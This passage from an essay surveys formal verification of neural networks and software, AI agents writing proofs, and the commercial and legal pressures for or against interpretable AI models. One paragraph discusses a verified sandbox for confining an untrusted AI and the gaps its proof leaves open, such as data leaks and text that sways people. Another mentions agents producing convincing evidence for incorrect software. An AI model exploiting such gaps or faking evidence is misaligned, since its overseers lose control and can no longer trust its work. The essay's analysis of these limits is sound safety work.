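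The properties are also narrow. A proof about one photograph covers only small changes to that photograph. The quadcopter result depends on a world model too, because the designers replaced the equations of flight with a small neural network trained to imitate them.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer in the main track; α,β-CROWN gave one. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, a far better result than the winner's if the proofs are correct. But ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere, and the transformer problems would rarely expose a false proof because they were chosen to leave out most cases with a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

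These methods can only just be applied to language models. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) bounded the next-token output of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 Small when the numbers representing each input token change slightly. By their calibration, these changes were typically only 3 to 7 percent of the change needed to turn a token into the nearest other token, so the guarantee doesn't cover changing even one word of a prompt. For deeper layers, the bounds also rely partly on sampled estimates with a safety margin, which are weaker than a full proof.

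### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Knowing how a network works can make a proof of its performance much shorter. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers to name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, so a computer can try them all.

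The researchers found that the transformers give much more attention to larger numbers and copy whichever number gets the most attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof can therefore check a much smaller set of inputs, each with at most three different numbers, and assume the worst-case order. Using more of this explanation shortens the proof further.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
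|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the main parts of the explanation | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. The third proof's guarantee is much weaker because the explanation is not quite complete. The networks contain small effects that look like noise, and a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. Suppose 100 unexplained parts each push a logit up or down by 0.1 at random. Their total effect would usually be around 1, but a proof would have to allow for 10. Gross and colleagues identify this as a key obstacle, and it would presumably get worse in larger networks.

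Researchers can also use the method to test explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that a faithful explanation leads to a tighter bound and a simpler proof, so an attractive but wrong one should do badly. Zhang and colleagues used a related approach to test a published explanation that labelled two attention heads in GPT-2 Small as detectors of repeated words. They could certify that one head kept its main focus under tiny changes to the input in all 60 test prompts, but could certify this for the other head in only one prompt. This suggests that the shared label hides a difference between the heads, although the failure to certify the second head doesn't prove that its behaviour changes.

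A more radical option is to extract the algorithm a network has learned and discard the network. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a tool that analyzed a network trained to add numbers and wrote an equivalent program in Python. The researchers then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. The proof covers only the program, so a developer would have to deploy it instead of the network. This is a toy example, and nobody has extracted a program that does the work of a large language model.

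### When AI writes the proofs

People used to write most proofs about software by hand. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the scarcity of verified software more to this work than to any gap in the theory. The paper finds that general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex now do better than systems built specially for proofs. In 2024, Omohundro relayed a forecast that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, which looks right, if anything too cautious.

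Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Nobody has to read them, because Lean checks every step.

People do have to read the statement being proved, and in this case it fits on one line: no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. A program confirmed that the agents had proved the same statement as the one in Lean's main mathematical library. The theorem also needs no world model, since it is about numbers, not measured quantities. Mathematics therefore avoids both problems that easier proof leaves unsolved.

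Software is nearly as favourable. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system, in 102 days. Its kernel, the program that controls the hardware, has 6,657 lines of code. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, roughly 240 for each line of the kernel. The work found 11 bugs in the kernel, some of which would have crashed it.

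One result is that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a list of errors. A computer that never printed anything would also satisfy this theorem, though running xv6 shows that it does reply. The proof also depends on a model of the processor, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official model they started from. If a precise description of a chip can be wrong, a model of a hospital or a city surely can be too.

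Tests of the AI-written zlib found faults in the same places. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how an AI agent attacked the program with more than 105 million test runs. The agent found no memory faults in the verified code, an excellent result for software of this kind. However, it found one in the software that runs all Lean programs, which the proof had assumed was correct. It also crashed the part that opens archive files, for which nobody had written a specification, using a 156-byte file labelled as containing several exabytes of data.

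AI can also write specifications. In *Lean Squad*, Syme (2026) describes agents that choose what to verify, write the specifications and prove the theorems with almost no human work. The agents proved more than 1,200 theorems about three existing programs and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. This works well for finding bugs, because an engineer can confirm each one separately. It is a weaker basis for a guarantee, because someone still has to decide whether the AI's specification matches what people want. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) warns that agents can just as easily produce convincing evidence for incorrect software. It therefore protects the specifications from the agents and concludes that people should now concentrate on the specifications.

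For AI safety, proofs that take little effort may be most useful for the software that confines an untrusted AI. The xv6 theorem covers a sandbox, a restricted mode for running programs that nobody has verified. No program in the sandbox can corrupt the kernel or change any files except through ones already open to it. This hard constraint requires no understanding of the program, which could be as opaque as any neural network. The proof doesn't rule out leaks of data between programs. The sandboxed program can also print any text on the screen, and no theorem covers how a person might act after reading it.

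## Whether developers will accept weaker models

Suppose a developer sells only interpretable models, and they are weaker or more expensive than its rivals' opaque ones. Customers leave, the developer has less money for its next model, and the most capable systems in the world are still opaque. The same reasoning applies to constraints that make a system noticeably less useful.

This can happen even if every developer would prefer that they all sell readable models. The table shows one developer's yearly profit in billions of dollars, using invented figures. Profits are higher when both developers sell readable models than when neither does, because there are fewer accidents and lawsuits.

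| | Rival sells readable models | Rival sells opaque models |
|---|---|---|
| Developer sells readable models | 5 | 1 |
| Developer sells opaque models | 7 | 4 |

The developer earns more by selling opaque models, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both sell opaque models and earn 4 each, when they could have earned 5 each by selling interpretable ones.

The argument fails if the numbers change enough. If readable models are nearly as capable as opaque ones, a developer gains little by defecting. Buyers might also pay extra for a system whose reasoning they can read; in this example, a premium of more than 3 would make the readable model the better choice in both columns. A law that banned opaque models, or heavily fined developers for using them, would have the same effect, provided it also covered the rival.

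In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that competition can drive a race to the bottom but argues that good practices also spread. He says that recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in it. This is one chief executive's account of the industry, though it seems plausible for practices that are easy to copy. A rival seems less likely to copy a design that would make its models far weaker.

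### Converting a handicap into years

OpenAI's models with mostly zero weights need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of similar ability. One way to understand such a number is to ask how long the industry takes to grow by that much. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), estimates for the research group Epoch AI that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The handicap in years is then

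ln(handicap) / ln(2.5)

which for a 100-fold handicap is 4.61 / 0.92, or about 5 years.

The last column below uses a faster rate. Epoch AI also estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4x per year and OpenAI's 3x.

| Extra compute needed | Years at 2.5-fold growth | Years at fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 2 times | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 10 times | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 100 times | 5.0 | 3.3 |
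| 1,000 times | 7.5 | 5.0 |

After five years, the developer would still be five years behind, because its rivals' compute would also have grown 100-fold. The calculation ignores better algorithms, which could shrink or widen the handicap.

Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year. With a 100-fold handicap, that would do the work of about $400 million spent on ordinary models, which is less than the $433 million Anthropic spent in 2023. (A dollar buys more computing now than it did then, so the company would not be quite back where it was.)

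Companies sometimes accept shorter delays. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on improving future models. Anthropic has also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, put that delay at six weeks. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the industry's quarterly chip sales rise about 11 percent in six weeks, so the delay is roughly comparable to using a design that needs 11 percent more compute. That is a real sacrifice, but it is little evidence about whether any company would accept a five-year delay.

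Developers would therefore accept a small handicap much more easily if it stayed fixed as models grew. Guide Labs claims that the handicap from its concept module does, though its evidence comes from small models. A 10 percent overhead would put the developer about five weeks behind.

### What the law asks for

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, someone who is refused a loan is already entitled to the specific reasons. A notice saying only that the applicant's score was too low does not satisfy the regulation that implements the Act.

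With a point score, the lender can calculate the reasons. For example, it can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, a method that the regulation's official commentary accepts. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for payment history, where the average is 40, and 25 for length of credit history, where the average is 35. Payment history comes first on the notice because it is 30 points below average, while length of credit history is only 10 below.

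A neural network has no such points, so a lender that uses one needs a post-hoc tool to estimate which factors mattered. The law does not forbid this, but it requires the stated reasons to be the ones that actually counted. Rudin's objection to imitations applies here, since an imitation might name a factor the network never used. But the commentary says that the lender need not explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant. The notice can be quite short, and a lender doesn't need a fully readable model to write one.

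The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used to assess people's creditworthiness or choose whom to hire, to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its output "where applicable". A separate article gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) states that the Act "mandates explainability for high-risk AI systems", but the Act's wording is looser than that.

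None of these provisions requires a model that is interpretable by design. A developer could try to comply using an opaque model with good documentation and a post-hoc tool, and regulators would have to decide whether that was enough. They will not decide soon, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

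The demand these laws create for reasons behind decisions is also strongest in lending and hiring, where much of the data comes in tables. Interpretable models often lose little accuracy on such data. The Act does not classify a frontier language model as high-risk merely because it is powerful.

### What happened when a language model had to use human features

Kenny and Shah (2024), in *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability*, tried to measure how much a stricter law would reduce a model's performance. They forced a language model to classify text using eight human-defined concepts, so that a regulator could inspect it. The restriction lowered its classification performance by 7.34 percent.

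They then tested the restricted model on people doing a realistic task. Those who used it worked faster than people who had no AI, and their confidence matched their performance better. This is encouraging for buyers who care about how well their staff work as well as the model's score. But a comparison with people who had no AI cannot show whether staff would do better with the readable model than with a more accurate opaque one, which a company choosing between the two would want to know.

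On some tasks, making a model readable may weaken it less. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026) had a language model write ten yes-or-no features in plain English for predicting whether people would repay home-equity credit. Some are numerical thresholds that anyone can check against a credit report. For each applicant, the language model fills in the ten answers, and a logistic regression weighs them.

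When the researchers instead asked the language model directly who was at risk, it did little better than guessing. It classified 81 percent of applicants as at risk, although only half were. The readable version did not have this bias. Developing it took 5,010 language model calls, but assessing each new applicant takes only one, the same as asking directly.

So a lender would gain by switching from that language model to the readable model. The gain from replacing boosted trees is less clear, because they perform much better on credit data than an untrained language model does.

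### Who uses readable models

Lenders and doctors have used point scores for decades. One common score, CHA₂DS₂-VASc, estimates the risk of stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat by adding points for age, earlier strokes and a few other conditions. Readable models are in wide use, but mostly in old and simple forms. Most of the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised are for radiology, where the data are images, and readable models have a weaker record on images.

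There is more evidence of interest in newer methods than of their use. In *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026) interview two Barclays analysts about monitoring AI by examining its internal parts. This keeps an opaque model in place, and the interview does not establish how much of the bank relies on this method.

The leading language models are all opaque. Guide Labs has built an interpretable one, Steerling-8B, which anyone can download. Julius Adebayo, the company's chief executive, says in his essay *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024, updated March 2026) that suppressing concepts in the model cut harmful outputs from 80 to 29 percent, a bigger reduction than training on 10,000 labelled examples achieved. The essay names no customers, and a buyer might hesitate over a model that still gave harmful outputs 29 percent of the time on such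 a test.

Several large AI companies offer constrained decoding, though no law requires it, because their customers' software needs answers in a fixed format. It costs little, and buyers notice immediately when it is missing, whereas they rarely notice a missing explanation until something goes wrong.

On some tabular datasets, readable models are as accurate as any other kind, so inaccuracy can't be the only reason they aren't more common. The journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, quoted at length in *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (Guillaud, 2026), thinks the problem is commercial. He argues that nobody will pay for a short list of conditions they can apply in their head, but people will buy a mysterious black box. He suggests that the law could require interpretable models at least where they perform as well as black boxes.

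This seems right about the rule list for re-arrest, which a court could copy from a published paper. A company that spent money on testing the list, training clerks and answering complaints could not stop a rival from selling the same list for less. A public body could pay for that work instead. The proposed law would, by definition, reduce accuracy very little, but someone would still have to decide what counts as equal performance, and a vendor would have a strong incentive to find a benchmark on which its black box did slightly better.

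Buyers might start paying for readability if other institutions rewarded it. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), of the company Lexsi Labs, argue that audits, certification, insurance and procurement could rest on models designed to be interpretable. If a readable lending model cost a bank $2 million a year in extra defaults but reduced its insurance premium by $3 million, the bank would switch even if it had no concern for AI safety. Insurers would need evidence that readable models cause fewer losses. They would also need a way to check a developer's claims, but *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* describes showing that a model contains no dangerous mechanism as a largely unsolved problem, even when the model's weights are public.

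### Rules for every frontier developer

In November 2026, Amodei proposed binding rules for companies that build the most capable models. As Stanton describes them, developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and the government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would also limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

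None of this requires a readable model. A regulator's power to block models could change developers' incentives, because they would then need evidence that satisfied the regulator. Suppose an opaque model would earn $10 billion but has a 50 percent chance of approval, while a readable one would earn $7 billion and has a 90 percent chance. The expected earnings are $5 billion and $6.3 billion, so the weaker model is the better investment. METR's reviewers thought that Anthropic's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and a regulator with the same standard might well refuse some opaque models. If the regulator accepted ordinary test results, developers would have no new reason to change their designs.

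A limit on capabilities could also help because, if every developer had to stop at the same level for a while, those with less efficient designs could catch up and then compete on other qualities, such as readability. A limit on the growth of compute would instead delay them further. If growth fell from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year, a 100-fold handicap in efficiency would take about 11 years to overcome instead of five.

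Universal rules matter because, as Amodei argues, a single company that defects can endanger the public even if the others are careful. American law would not bind developers in China. Amodei would try to hold them back with export controls on chips, limits on remote access to data centres and better security for model weights. If those measures failed, the competitive argument against accepting weaker models would still apply between countries.

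David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote him as complaining that it imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that would be too high for the many small custom models businesses use. A $5 million assessment would equal about 0.01 percent of Anthropic's yearly compute spending and a quarter of a start-up's $20 million budget.

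This objection is particularly awkward for supporters of readable models because Guide Labs is itself a start-up. Rules meant to favour safer designs could put some of the companies developing those designs out of business. Amodei's proposals are for frontier models, though, and a threshold that exempted small developers would answer much of the objection. Safety advocates would oppose a high threshold, as VandeHei and Allen note, because people can download small models and remove their safeguards.

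Sacks had also argued in September that AI companies don't need the government's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). That is true, and Anthropic's six-week delay is an example. But it doesn't address the competitive argument that a company, though free to slow down, will lose ground if it does so alone.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, David Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but does not want the industry to police itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it. His suspicion of the proposal is reasonable, and it supports having someone other than the leading companies write the rules.

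The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in late September, but by early December there were no new laws. Democrats take control of Congress in January and say AI will be a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed.
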